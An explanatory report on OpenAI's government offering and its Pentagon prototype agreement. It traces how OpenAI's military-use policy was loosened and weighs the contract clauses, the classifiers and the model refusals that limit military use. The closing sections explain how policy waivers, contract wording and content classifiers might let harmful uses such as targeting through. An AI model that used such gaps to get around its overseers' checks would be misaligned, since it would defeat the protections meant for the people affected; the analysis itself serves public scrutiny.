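# OpenAI for Government and the Pentagon's $200 million pilot contract

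## What did OpenAI launch, and what did the Pentagon buy?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, offers its products to federal, state and local government in the United States under the name OpenAI for Government, which it launched on 16 June 2025. The same day, the US Defense Department announced an agreement worth up to $200 million under which OpenAI Public Sector LLC, the company's arm for government work, would develop AI prototypes for the military. The buyer was the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), created in 2022 to merge several earlier AI efforts and give the armed services a central source of expertise and infrastructure.

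### What OpenAI gathered under one name

Most of what OpenAI launched that day already existed. The launch brought together ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI had released five months earlier, and the company's work with the US National Laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury (OpenAI, 2025).

ChatGPT Gov is a version of ChatGPT that an agency installs in its own account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so that the agency manages security, privacy and compliance itself. OpenAI argued in *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) that this would speed up agencies' internal approval for handling sensitive non-public data. The features were largely those of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations: shared conversations, file uploads, chatbots that staff can set up for particular jobs, and an administrator console.

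Government use of ChatGPT was by then wide but fairly light. OpenAI counted more than 90,000 users in over 3,500 federal, state and local agencies, who had sent some 18 million messages since 2024, or about 200 each. The Air Force Research Laboratory used it for administration and basic coding, and Minnesota's translation office used it to translate state services. OpenAI reported in January that Pennsylvania's employees saved about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks "on the days they used it". The company repeated the figure in June without that qualification, which makes the saving sound larger than it was.

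The June offer also included hands-on support, advance information about upcoming products and, "on a limited basis", custom models for national security. The custom models matter most for the question of limits, because a model made for one customer may behave differently from the public version of ChatGPT.

The initiative's civilian work has kept growing. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a multi-year agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) says governments pay half price for usage and no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user per month.

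### Two descriptions of one agreement

OpenAI presented the pilot as a way to help the Pentagon find and prototype uses of AI that could "transform its administrative operations". Its three examples were health care for service members and their families, the analysis of programme and acquisition data, and "proactive cyber defense". The company said every use would have to follow its usage policies.

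The Department of Defense described the same award in its daily contract list, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), which says OpenAI would develop prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" here means running the department as a large organisation. OpenAI's examples belong in that category, though cyber defence is perhaps on the border. The word "warfighting" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement.

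The two descriptions are consistent, since OpenAI gave examples and the department gave the scope. But someone who read only OpenAI's post would have thought the agreement was narrower than it was. The department's wording is the better guide to what the agreement allows.

Neither side explained what OpenAI would build. The next day, a CDAO official gave slightly more detail in comments for Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, saying the work would go beyond the department's existing language models and "prototype agentic workflows". An agent here is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps with some independence. Breaking Defense described this as a virtual assistant for mundane jobs.

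The official also promised partnerships with other leading AI companies, and these followed within a month. On 14 July 2025 CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, for agentic workflows "across a variety of mission areas". OpenAI's award appears to be its June agreement announced again, not another $200 million. Doug Matty, who then headed CDAO, said the technology would serve tasks in the "warfighting domain as well as intelligence, business, and enterprise information systems", so the broad wording of June's notice was not a clerical error.

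### How an other transaction agreement works

Most federal purchasing follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook on competition, pricing and accounting. The OpenAI deal does not. It is an other transaction agreement, a contract form that lets the department buy prototypes outside most of those rules. (The 9 in the middle of its number, HQ0883-25-9-0012, marks it as one.)

The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* allows the department to sign such agreements. Its definition of a "prototype" includes a pilot of commercial technology for defence purposes, which roughly describes trying out ChatGPT's underlying models in a military office. The department must also meet one of several conditions, most commonly that a "nontraditional" defence contractor plays a significant part. For a project expected to cost between $100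 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must determine in writing that this type of agreement is essential to the project's success. The department has to notify Congress before signing a prototype agreement only if the project is expected to cost more than $500 million.

The form is valuable to a company because of the contract that can follow. If the department chose the company through competition and the company completes the prototype successfully, the department can give it a production contract without inviting rivals to bid. For software, production can simply mean keeping the tool running and extending it to more users.

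*Prototype Other Transactions*, a guide from Defense Acquisition University, the department's school for procurement staff, defines "successfully" broadly. An official may certify success in writing if the project met its key technical goals, satisfied the measures written into the agreement, or produced an especially favourable or unexpected result. The official may do so before the project ends, and for one part of it while other parts are unfinished. A follow-on contract above $100 million also requires a written finding that it is essential to critical national security objectives, and notice to the congressional defence committees.

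A small prototype can therefore lead to a large contract awarded without competitive bidding. That risk is smaller in OpenAI's case because three rivals hold parallel agreements and could qualify by the same route.

The usual complaint about these agreements is that they limit oversight. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) that they are flexible and attract firms new to defence, but show the government less of a contractor's costs than a standard contract would. The department committed over $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024. GAO found that the department does not know how many of them led to production, because it does not track the standard contracts that follow. As a result, nobody can reliably say how often pilots like OpenAI's lead to lasting purchases.

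### The money and the dates

Newspapers and OpenAI led with the contract's $200 million ceiling. The Defense Department legally committed (obligated) $1,999,998 when it awarded the contract, about 1% of that ceiling. The later figures come from an entry dated 31 March 2026 in HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts.

| | Department's notice, June 2025 | HigherGov record, March 2026 |
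|---|---|---|
| Value of the agreement | $200,000,000 | $1,999,999 |
| Money obligated | $1,999,998 | about $2.0 million |
| End date | July 2026 | 15 June 2027 |
| Place of work | mainly the Washington area | Las Vegas, Nevada |

According to this record, the agreement's value had risen by one dollar in nine months, which must be a bookkeeping change. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* lists the agreement as "100% funded" at that value and mentions the $200 million only in the copied text of the original notice. The $200 million was a ceiling that the department had no obligation to reach, and by March 2026 it had used hardly any of that amount.

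These figures do not show that the work was trivial, since the department may pay for related work through other contracts and its reports may lag behind events. They also do not cover anything after March 2026, when the relationship was widening quickly. And the public can check less than it once could. The journalist Jack Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that other transaction agreements do not appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main spending website, and that the older database that did include them has begun redirecting visitors to a site that requires a login.

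Poulson's main finding is that US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training" in October 2025. The agreement attracted almost no notice. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists it at $3.5 million, all of it obligated, which is 75% more than the department had committed under the better-known pilot.

The end date has moved too. The department announced July 2026, while HigherGov's data shows an original date of 15 June 2026 and a new one a year later. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a report on contract papers, also gives a two-year term. Those papers include a February 2026 modification, or numbered amendment, whose text is in dispute. When the award was new, Breaking Defense contrasted it with the Pentagon's other big technology deals, which run for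 many years and guarantee only a small part of the headline sum. With 1% committed and the term doubled, the pilot now looks much more like those deals.

### What the contract papers ask for

For more than a year, the public knew about the agreement only from a paragraph and a blog post. In September 2026, the news site The Intercept published its findings from more than 400 pages of contract papers on the four companies' deals. It had obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has put the papers online. The government blacked out many passages, and the department and OpenAI say that two of the documents are drafts released by mistake. The Intercept discloses that it is also suing OpenAI over copyright. But the main tasks come from quoted contract language, much of it common to all four companies.

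The stated aim is to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Under that heading, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes these tasks:

- Information sharing in both directions. The companies brief the department on how their models perform, where others are using them and what is coming next, and comment on its plans for adopting AI. The department may give them test data for military uses, briefings on operations and threats, and its own strategies.
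- Risk forecasting and "threat ideation" exercises, in which the companies predict what dangers the next models and features might bring, so that the department can avoid "strategic surprise".
- Tabletop exercises: engineers and policy experts from the companies play through simulated situations with defence staff.
- Training, through seminars and technical meetings.
- Repeated refinement of the models on real problems, in areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

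Much of this is advice. The department was buying the time of people who know the models well, along with a look at what the laboratories expected to build next. Besides money, the companies got a view of military needs that an ordinary software vendor would not have. The last item on the list, autonomous systems, fits OpenAI's June 2025 account worst because such systems are hard to classify as administrative operations. That phrase is broad, though, and the papers do not show which systems OpenAI worked on, if any.

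Later versions of the contract added deliverables whose descriptions the government withheld, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality. OpenAI had offered governments "hands-on support" from the start. An amendment of 27 February 2026, which extended the company's work to classified networks, provides for its engineers to work alongside military users, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations around the world.

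### From the pilot to ChatGPT Mil

Most defence employees will instead encounter OpenAI's technology on GenAI.mil, the department's internal portal for generative AI. The portal opened on 9 December 2025 with a single tool, Google's Gemini. Two months later, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT for the portal, intended for unclassified work such as summarising policy documents, drafting contract papers, and writing internal reports and compliance checklists. OpenAI said the data would stay inside the government's systems and that it would not train its public or commercial models on them.

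Getting ChatGPT onto GenAI.mil took longer than OpenAI expected. In June 2026 the company was still aiming for "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*), but the launch came on Monday 31 August (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the closed environment in which the model runs, and the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. A former defence official who had worked on such tests called the process "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

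The product, ChatGPT Mil, offers chat, files, projects and custom chatbots. The department has approved it for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive enough to need protection but not secret. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Grok, xAI's model, joined the portal in the same rollout. OpenAI wrote in February that three million people used GenAI.mil, but the launch release from the Department of War (also the Defense Department's name since September 2025) said only that ChatGPT Mil was built to support that many. Three million is the size of the workforce that can have access, and is a poor measure of how many people use it.

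Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they do not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI's reason was partly that ChatGPT needs a good connection and a lot of computing power. OpenAI staff suggested using the models for disaster planning with civilian agencies, supply and maintenance records, and transport paperwork, which is very close to what the company had described in June 2025.

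The department calls the launch "the adoption phase" of a partnership that began in 2025. It did not name the contract that pays for ChatGPT Mil, so the launch doesn't establish that the chatbot is the pilot's finished prototype or that the department has used its power to buy without competition. The pilot agreement is more clearly linked to the classified networks, because in that case the two sides amended the agreement itself.

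## Which military uses do OpenAI's usage policies forbid?

OpenAI's June 2025 announcement set only one limit, that all use cases "must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines". The next day a company official told Breaking Defense that these "prohibit its use for the development or use of weapons".

OpenAI's usage policies apply to everyone who uses its services. The company has revised them four times since the start of 2024, so what they forbid depends on the date. The pilot could hardly have gone ahead under the 2023 rules.

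### The old ban and its removal

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm". The listed examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare", according to the copy in an appendix to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). A separate entry prohibited use for high-risk government decisions in areas such as criminal justice and asylum.

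"Military and warfare" was listed under a heading about physical harm, so someone could have argued that the ban did not cover harmless tasks, such as translating a canteen menu for an army base. People at OpenAI seem to have read it more strictly. Anna Makanju, then the company's vice president of global affairs, called it "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" in an interview for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on these rules, recalls "a complete prohibition on military use" when she joined in 2021 in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*.

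It is less clear whether OpenAI enforced the ban. In 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it. By January 2024 some US military staff already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*.

That article revealed the rewrite of 10 January. OpenAI had split its rules into three lists. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes them as a "universal" set plus extra rules for people who build on its models or offer custom chatbots in its store. The universal set told users not to harm themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. This wording was slightly broader than the old list, which had named only the development of weapons. But OpenAI had removed the words "military and warfare",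 and in its public log of changes it said only that the new version was clearer and gave more specific guidance.

OpenAI gave two reasons for changing its policy. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, because ordinary users could now build their own chatbots. The company also wanted to do some national security work. It was helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develop tools for securing open-source software, and had held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. OpenAI told Engadget it was "not clear" whether its old policy would have allowed such projects (*OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology for*).

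The first reason explains why the document is shorter, but not why OpenAI cut "military and warfare", which is only three words and easy to remember. The second reason is much more convincing, and OpenAI was open about it once reporters asked.

### What the critics said

Felix declined to tell The Intercept whether the rule against harm covered all military use. He said the policy disallowed any use, "including by the military", to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property. Three researchers who spoke to The Intercept thought this left a great deal open.

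Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. She objected that the new policy emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law over safety, when much weapons development and warfare is lawful. She also argued that language models are too biased and inaccurate for war, and that using them there would lead to more civilian casualties. Felix's answer partly addresses her objections, because OpenAI's rule covered lawful weapons too. But it doesn't address errors in permitted work, such as misreading an intelligence report, which can also get people killed.

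Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, criticised the timing, given the reported use of AI to target people in Gaza. She also called the language vague and asked how OpenAI meant to enforce it. Felix said the company had chosen weapons and injury as "clear examples", but Myers West's doubt was about the less clear uses between those and office work.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, raised the objection that has proved most important. She expected the shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" to let OpenAI support "operational infrastructures" as long as nobody was developing a weapon in the narrow sense. She argued that a weapon belongs to a larger system that includes command and control, so it would be "disingenuous" to help run a warfighting platform while denying any part in using weapons. The Intercept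 reported no reply from OpenAI on this point, and OpenAI took a position on it only two and a half years later.

### From the rewrite to the pilot

OpenAI (2024) gave a fuller account of its approach on 24 October 2024, the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security. The company wrote that its policies prohibited using its technology "to harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". Its product policy and national security teams would formally review each proposed use against the policies and a set of values such as safety and accountability. The company said it might later work on scientific research, logistics, translation, summarising documents, and studying how to reduce civilian harm.

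None of that is close to combat, unlike the partnership with the defence contractor Anduril that OpenAI announced less than six weeks later, on 4 December. The companies would combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's defence systems and its Lattice software to help US and allied forces "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time", according to their joint release, reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reports that the work would include training OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations.

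The word "respond" is ambiguous. It could mean warning the people on the ground, jamming the drone's signal, or shooting the drone down, which uses a weapon and destroys property. The release also mentions threats from crewed aircraft, although it describes the partnership as focused on drones. OpenAI presumably reasoned that stopping an attack on soldiers prevents harm. That is a reasonable moral position, but the rule was not written that way. Applying the October sentence literally would have required OpenAI to keep its models out of the final step.

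By June 2025, OpenAI already had a military partner and an internal procedure for approving such work. The usage policies in force when it announced the pilot dated from 29 January 2025. In its log, OpenAI describes that revision only as clarifying "prohibitions under applicable laws", and the official's comment to Breaking Defense closely matches the 2024 wording on weapons. The pilot therefore very probably began under the weapons rule of January 2024.

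### How the rules have changed since

The next revision took effect on 29 October 2025, four months into the pilot. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) extended the weapons rule to "development, procurement, or use" and specified that it covered conventional weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. It also banned use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". OpenAI had been reviewing such uses since at least 2024, but its public rules now required approval. The revised policies also banned automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review.

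As written, this was the strictest version since the old military ban. It let OpenAI veto any use in the field, and its weapons rule stated no exceptions.

In July 2026 OpenAI published its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which covers the use of force in much more detail. The company says it will not support uses of force that lack "appropriate human judgment and accountability". A person does not have to approve every action the system takes, but people must make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target, the area and the duration. "Targeting-related uses are therefore not categorically disallowed," the company writes, although systems that automate large parts of targeting need "heightened scrutiny". OpenAI does not draw its line between offence and defence because, it says, the same capability can serve either.

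This belatedly answers Suchman's point and the question Felix would not address. OpenAI accepts that its technology may form part of a system for using force, and relies on human control of that system. The company calls the principles an "evolution" in its approach. It adds in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that the principles apply to its existing work with the Department of War and are consistent with the contractual limits it had announced earlier in the year.

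OpenAI brought the principles into its usage policies on 20 November 2026. The current text, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), keeps the October 2025 rule on weapons and adds law enforcement to the uses that need approval. A new passage on "OpenAI-approved use" allows the company to grant particular partners case-by-case exceptions to some restrictions. OpenAI gives national security as the example. An exception may require written terms and covers only the approved partner, use and conditions.

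The policies still contain the sentence about weapons, but OpenAI can now apparently waive it for a customer like the Pentagon. The passage does not list which restrictions are open to exceptions. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the company's summary of the changes, mentions the approval requirements but not the exceptions. It also says that "any express permissions" in existing agreements continue to apply, so a signed contract may allow something the public rules forbid.

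### Four test cases

The table shows how three versions of the rules apply to four tasks a defence employee might give a model. These are interpretations of the wording, and OpenAI might decide some of them differently.

| Task | Until 10 January 2024 | January 2024 wording | Since 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a procurement memo | No | Yes | Yes, with approval; buying weapons would need an exception |
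| Defending a military network | No, though OpenAI called this unclear | Yes | Yes, with approval |
| Summarising intelligence for a target list | No | Unclear | Possibly, with approval and close scrutiny |
| Designing a munition | No | No | No, unless OpenAI grants an exception |

**The procurement memo** was the safest of the four under the January 2024 wording, because buying a weapon is neither developing nor using one. In October 2025, OpenAI added the word "procurement". Read literally, the rule now forbids a contracting officer from using ChatGPT to buy missiles, though not printers. OpenAI may well have been thinking of private buyers and traffickers. But the Pentagon buys a lot of weapons, and the pilot's stated purposes include looking at acquisition data. Either OpenAI reads its rule more narrowly than the words suggest, or much routine defence paperwork depends on an exception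 or a permission in the contract.

**Defending a network** is the kind of work OpenAI cited as its reason for dropping the old ban, and the company now promotes it. In July 2026 it reported that it had set up cyber defence partnerships with eight countries and with EU institutions in the previous month. Whether the policy permits the work is doubtful only when the defenders want to break into the attacker's own servers. The current policy forbids the "compromise, or breach of another's system", so a counter-attack would seem to need an exception. The principles would not rule out a counter-attack merely because it is offensive.

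**The munition** is a simpler case. Every version of the policy bans weapons development, and this is the only case that the official's June 2025 comment settles. But the current principles don't include weapons development in their list of national security uses that OpenAI will not support. For an approved partner, the ban therefore rests entirely on the general policy, to which OpenAI may grant exceptions. Nothing in the documents suggests that it has granted one for designing weapons.

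Support for "warfighting" is hardest to separate from the use of weapons when a model helps compile a target list. Suppose an analyst asks a model to condense fifty reports on a building, and an officer then uses the summary to decide whether to bomb it. The model has only summarised text, which OpenAI named in October 2024 as a suitable national security task. But the summary's purpose is to help choose what to destroy, and Felix had said that OpenAI disallowed any use to injure people or destroy property.

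The January 2024 wording can be read narrowly, as restricting what the model itself does, or broadly, as restricting the purpose of the work it supports. The narrow reading would allow almost everything short of firing the weapon. The broad reading, applied consistently, would forbid even maintaining a bomber's supply records, which would seem to leave little of the pilot's "warfighting" side. OpenAI's principles now largely favour the narrow reading, but apply it on a sliding scale. Reviewers consider the system's role in targeting, how close it is to the use of force, and whether people can effectively manage it. A summary that an analyst checks against the original reports would probably pass. A ranked list of targets that officers approve in a few seconds each probably should not, because the principles require human judgement to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal".

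A real case came up in February 2026, after the Pentagon had chosen two defence companies working with OpenAI to compete in developing voice-controlled software for drone swarms. People familiar with the project told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Shoker recounts that OpenAI said the use of its open-source models in the trial would have to comply with its usage policy. She points out that this settles very little, because one can treat a voice tool in the chain of steps leading to a strike as part of the weapon, or treat the model in isolation and call it transcription. Shoker thinks AI companies keep such policies vague so that their leaders have "optionality",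 meaning room to decide later. The history of this rule fits her opinion fairly well.

### Was the rewrite made for this contract?

The old policy would on its face have barred the pilot, so OpenAI had to remove or waive the ban before it could sign. Prototyping AI for warfighting under an agreement with the Defense Department is military use in the ordinary sense, and even the health care and paperwork uses OpenAI described would have fallen under what Makanju called a blanket prohibition.

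OpenAI's DARPA project, rather than this award, seems to have been the immediate reason it removed the ban. The company already had other defence work at the time, and the award came seventeen months later. When The Washington Times (2024) asked whether the DARPA project had broken the earlier rules, OpenAI replied that this had been unclear and that it wanted clarity. The reply is rather awkward for the company because it suggests that OpenAI took on the work first and changed the rules afterwards.

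There is better evidence that OpenAI generally wanted to work with the military. In January 2024 it said it wanted to be able to discuss national security projects, and in April 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at Vanderbilt University that "we have to and are proud to" engage in the field, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract*. The Pentagon's timetable also counts against a specific link. When OpenAI dropped the ban, CDAO still had a task force studying whether generative AI was reliable and useful enough for the department. Breaking Defense reports that the task force did not give its qualified approval until December 2024.

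## What enforces the limits on military use?

OpenAI can waive parts of its usage policies for an approved partner, so the policies alone don't establish what the Pentagon may do. Five things could stop a defence employee from using OpenAI's models in ways the company prohibits, and different people control each of them.

| Limit | Who controls it | How it stops a use |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policies | OpenAI, which can rewrite them or grant exceptions | OpenAI withholds its approval |
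| Contract terms | OpenAI and the department, by signed modification | OpenAI objects, and can terminate if the department breaks them |
| Safety stack and the model's refusals | OpenAI, as long as it runs the model | Software blocks the request, or the model declines it |
| OpenAI staff on site | OpenAI employs them; the government gives them clearance and access | Someone notices a problem and reports it |
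| Law and department policy | Congress, the president and the courts; the department writes its own policy | Military lawyers, commanders or judges step in |

OpenAI calls the technical safeguards it runs around a model the safety stack. They include classifiers, separate programs that look for forbidden uses. The model itself is also trained to refuse certain requests. These technical limits can stop a use as someone attempts it. The other limits mostly depend on somebody finding out what a user is doing, which very few people can do on a classified network.

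### When somebody else runs the model

When an agency hosts ChatGPT Gov in its own Azure account, the model still refuses whatever OpenAI trained it to refuse. But Microsoft and the agency control which classifiers and monitoring are switched on, and OpenAI presumably sees little of the conversations. OpenAI's usage policies may still apply, but it would have to learn of any violation from someone else.

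The Pentagon seems to have had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft while OpenAI still banned military use. The Intercept (2024) reported that Microsoft began selling GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023, seven months before OpenAI dropped the ban. Wired later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in 2023. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Wired article, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year under Microsoft's own terms of service.

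The evidence for the sales is stronger than the evidence for the testing, but the sales alone show that a usage policy is weak when another company delivers the product. If Microsoft's terms applied, OpenAI's ban didn't cover the Pentagon, because the Pentagon was Microsoft's customer.

### The Pentagon asks for "any lawful use"

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum of 9 January 2026, says the department must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. OpenAI's June 2025 condition that every use follow its usage policies is the kind of constraint the department wanted to avoid.

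The memo also gives some idea of how firm the department's own rules are. Hegseth told CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy, and he ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive requirements not set by statute. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend.

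The Pentagon made the same demand over ChatGPT's place on GenAI.mil, a portal OpenAI went on to join. According to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, the Pentagon wanted the chatbot for "all lawful uses", which meant that OpenAI could not restrict uses on moral or technical grounds.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to extend its own agreement to classified networks without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Decoder reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current law leaves gaps, for example around mass surveillance using commercial data sets. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March 2026, Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

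But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse, writing in late November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expected the court to agree.

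### The terms for classified networks

OpenAI signed its own terms for classified networks on 27 February 2026 and published the main clauses the next day. The terms modified the June 2025 pilot agreement, although OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents them as an agreement reached "yesterday". The 27 February document that The Intercept obtained is an amended version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) likewise treats the March additions as changes to the June 2025 contract.

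The Pentagon and OpenAI changed the terms of the same deal that OpenAI had said its usage policies would govern. The published clauses do not mention them, and a clause allowing "all lawful purposes" looks a lot like one of the "express permissions" that the November 2026 policy update left in force.

OpenAI says it has three red lines, meaning uses it rules out entirely. The contract language is narrower in each case.

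| Red line | Published contract wording |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information (February); no intentional domestic surveillance (March) |
| No directing autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct" them where an existing rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | The system will not take over such decisions where an existing rule requires human approval |

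The opening clause lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. Uses are therefore permitted by default, and to object to one, OpenAI has to find a clause that forbids it. The department's lawyers will usually be the first to decide what is lawful, and the department sets its own operational requirements.

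The weapons clause has two qualifications that the red line lacks. One is the word "independently". If a model picked targets for a group of drones and an officer approved the list with one click, the department could say that the model did not direct anything independently because a person took part.

The other qualification is that the ban applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If department policy allowed a defensive system to fire without a person's approval, the clause would not stop an OpenAI model from directing that system entirely by itself. Because the Department is a party to the contract and writes its own policy, it also has a good deal of control over what the contract forbids.

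The clause on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a human's approval "under the same authorities". If no rule requires a person to approve a decision about someone's security clearance, for example, the clause does not add that requirement.

The February text set weak limits on surveillance. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, which suggests that monitoring with some constraints was acceptable, and it did not mention data that anyone can buy. It also barred domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That act restricts the use of the military as police. OpenAI nonetheless said on 28 February that the contract made explicit that mass domestic surveillance was not a lawful use.

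Two days later OpenAI published stronger language. The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the department accepts that this forbids deliberate tracking, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI also said the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement, but the clauses OpenAI quoted do not include that assurance.

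The word "intentionally" still allows some collection of Americans' data. If an analyst asks a model to sort phone records from a foreign port and some of the phones belong to American tourists, the analyst has not set out to watch Americans. Most surveillance rules need to allow for such accidents, or foreign intelligence work would be impossible. But to show a violation, an outsider would have to prove what the analyst intended, and a search that regularly and predictably picks up Americans might still count as unintentional.

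Axios reported on 3 March that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new wording, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI told The Intercept in September that its "signed agreement" reflects all three red lines, but neither of The Intercept's reports on the papers mentions a signed copy of the March text.

### Do the clauses add anything to existing law?

Critics mainly complain that the contract's terms mostly fail to enforce the limits on military use. The Decoder reports that legal experts doubt the red lines mean much without explicit exceptions to lawful use, and that Amodei called the contract "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo. Amodei runs a competitor and was in his own dispute with the Pentagon at the time. But the published wording on weapons and automated decisions supports the complaint, because those bans apply only where another rule already applies.

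The complaint is less convincing for the March language on surveillance. Amodei's example of a gap in the law was surveillance through commercial data, and the new clause forbids deliberately tracking Americans with such data. A department lawyer might argue that the clause bans only what the law bans, because it begins "Consistent with applicable laws". That reading seems strained, since the department expressly accepts the limit on purchased data.

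Repeating the law in a contract also has some value. People under illegal surveillance rarely know about it, so they can rarely sue. A company with the same rule in its contract has its own grounds for ending the agreement if the government breaks it.

OpenAI says the contract is only one of several layers of protection. The company claims the deal has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's. It criticises other laboratories for weakening their technical safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies, though it named no limit besides usage policies in its own June 2025 announcement.

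OpenAI says the department can't loosen the limits by changing the rules later, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text supports this in only one place, where it cites DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, with its date, 25 January 2023. But that sentence is about testing AI before deployment. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date. The surveillance clauses name the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those years are when Congress passed them, and it has amended both since.

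Unless an unpublished clause fixes the date of the applicable policy, the department could argue that a new policy on human control changes what the contract allows. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board is relevant here because a department directive is not a statute. Nothing indicates that the board has waived any rule on autonomous weapons.

The deployment is also cloud-only, so the models run in data centres and not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. The cloud-only restriction is an obstacle for a weapon that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. It is much less of an obstacle for a weapon with a good connection, which could take instructions from a data centre, and it does not stop the models from being used to choose targets beforehand. The restriction also covers only this deployment.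 A defence contractor can run OpenAI's open-source models on its own hardware, and companies in the drone swarm trial were planning to use such models.

The safety stack is the best part of OpenAI's case. The company says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack, will not supply "guardrails off" models, and can run and update classifiers to verify for itself that nobody crosses the red lines. It can therefore block a request without first winning a dispute over the meaning of "independently". But classifiers are better at detecting a request's content than its purpose. For example, a request to summarise fifty reports on a building looks much the same whether the officer wants to bomb the building or evacuate it.

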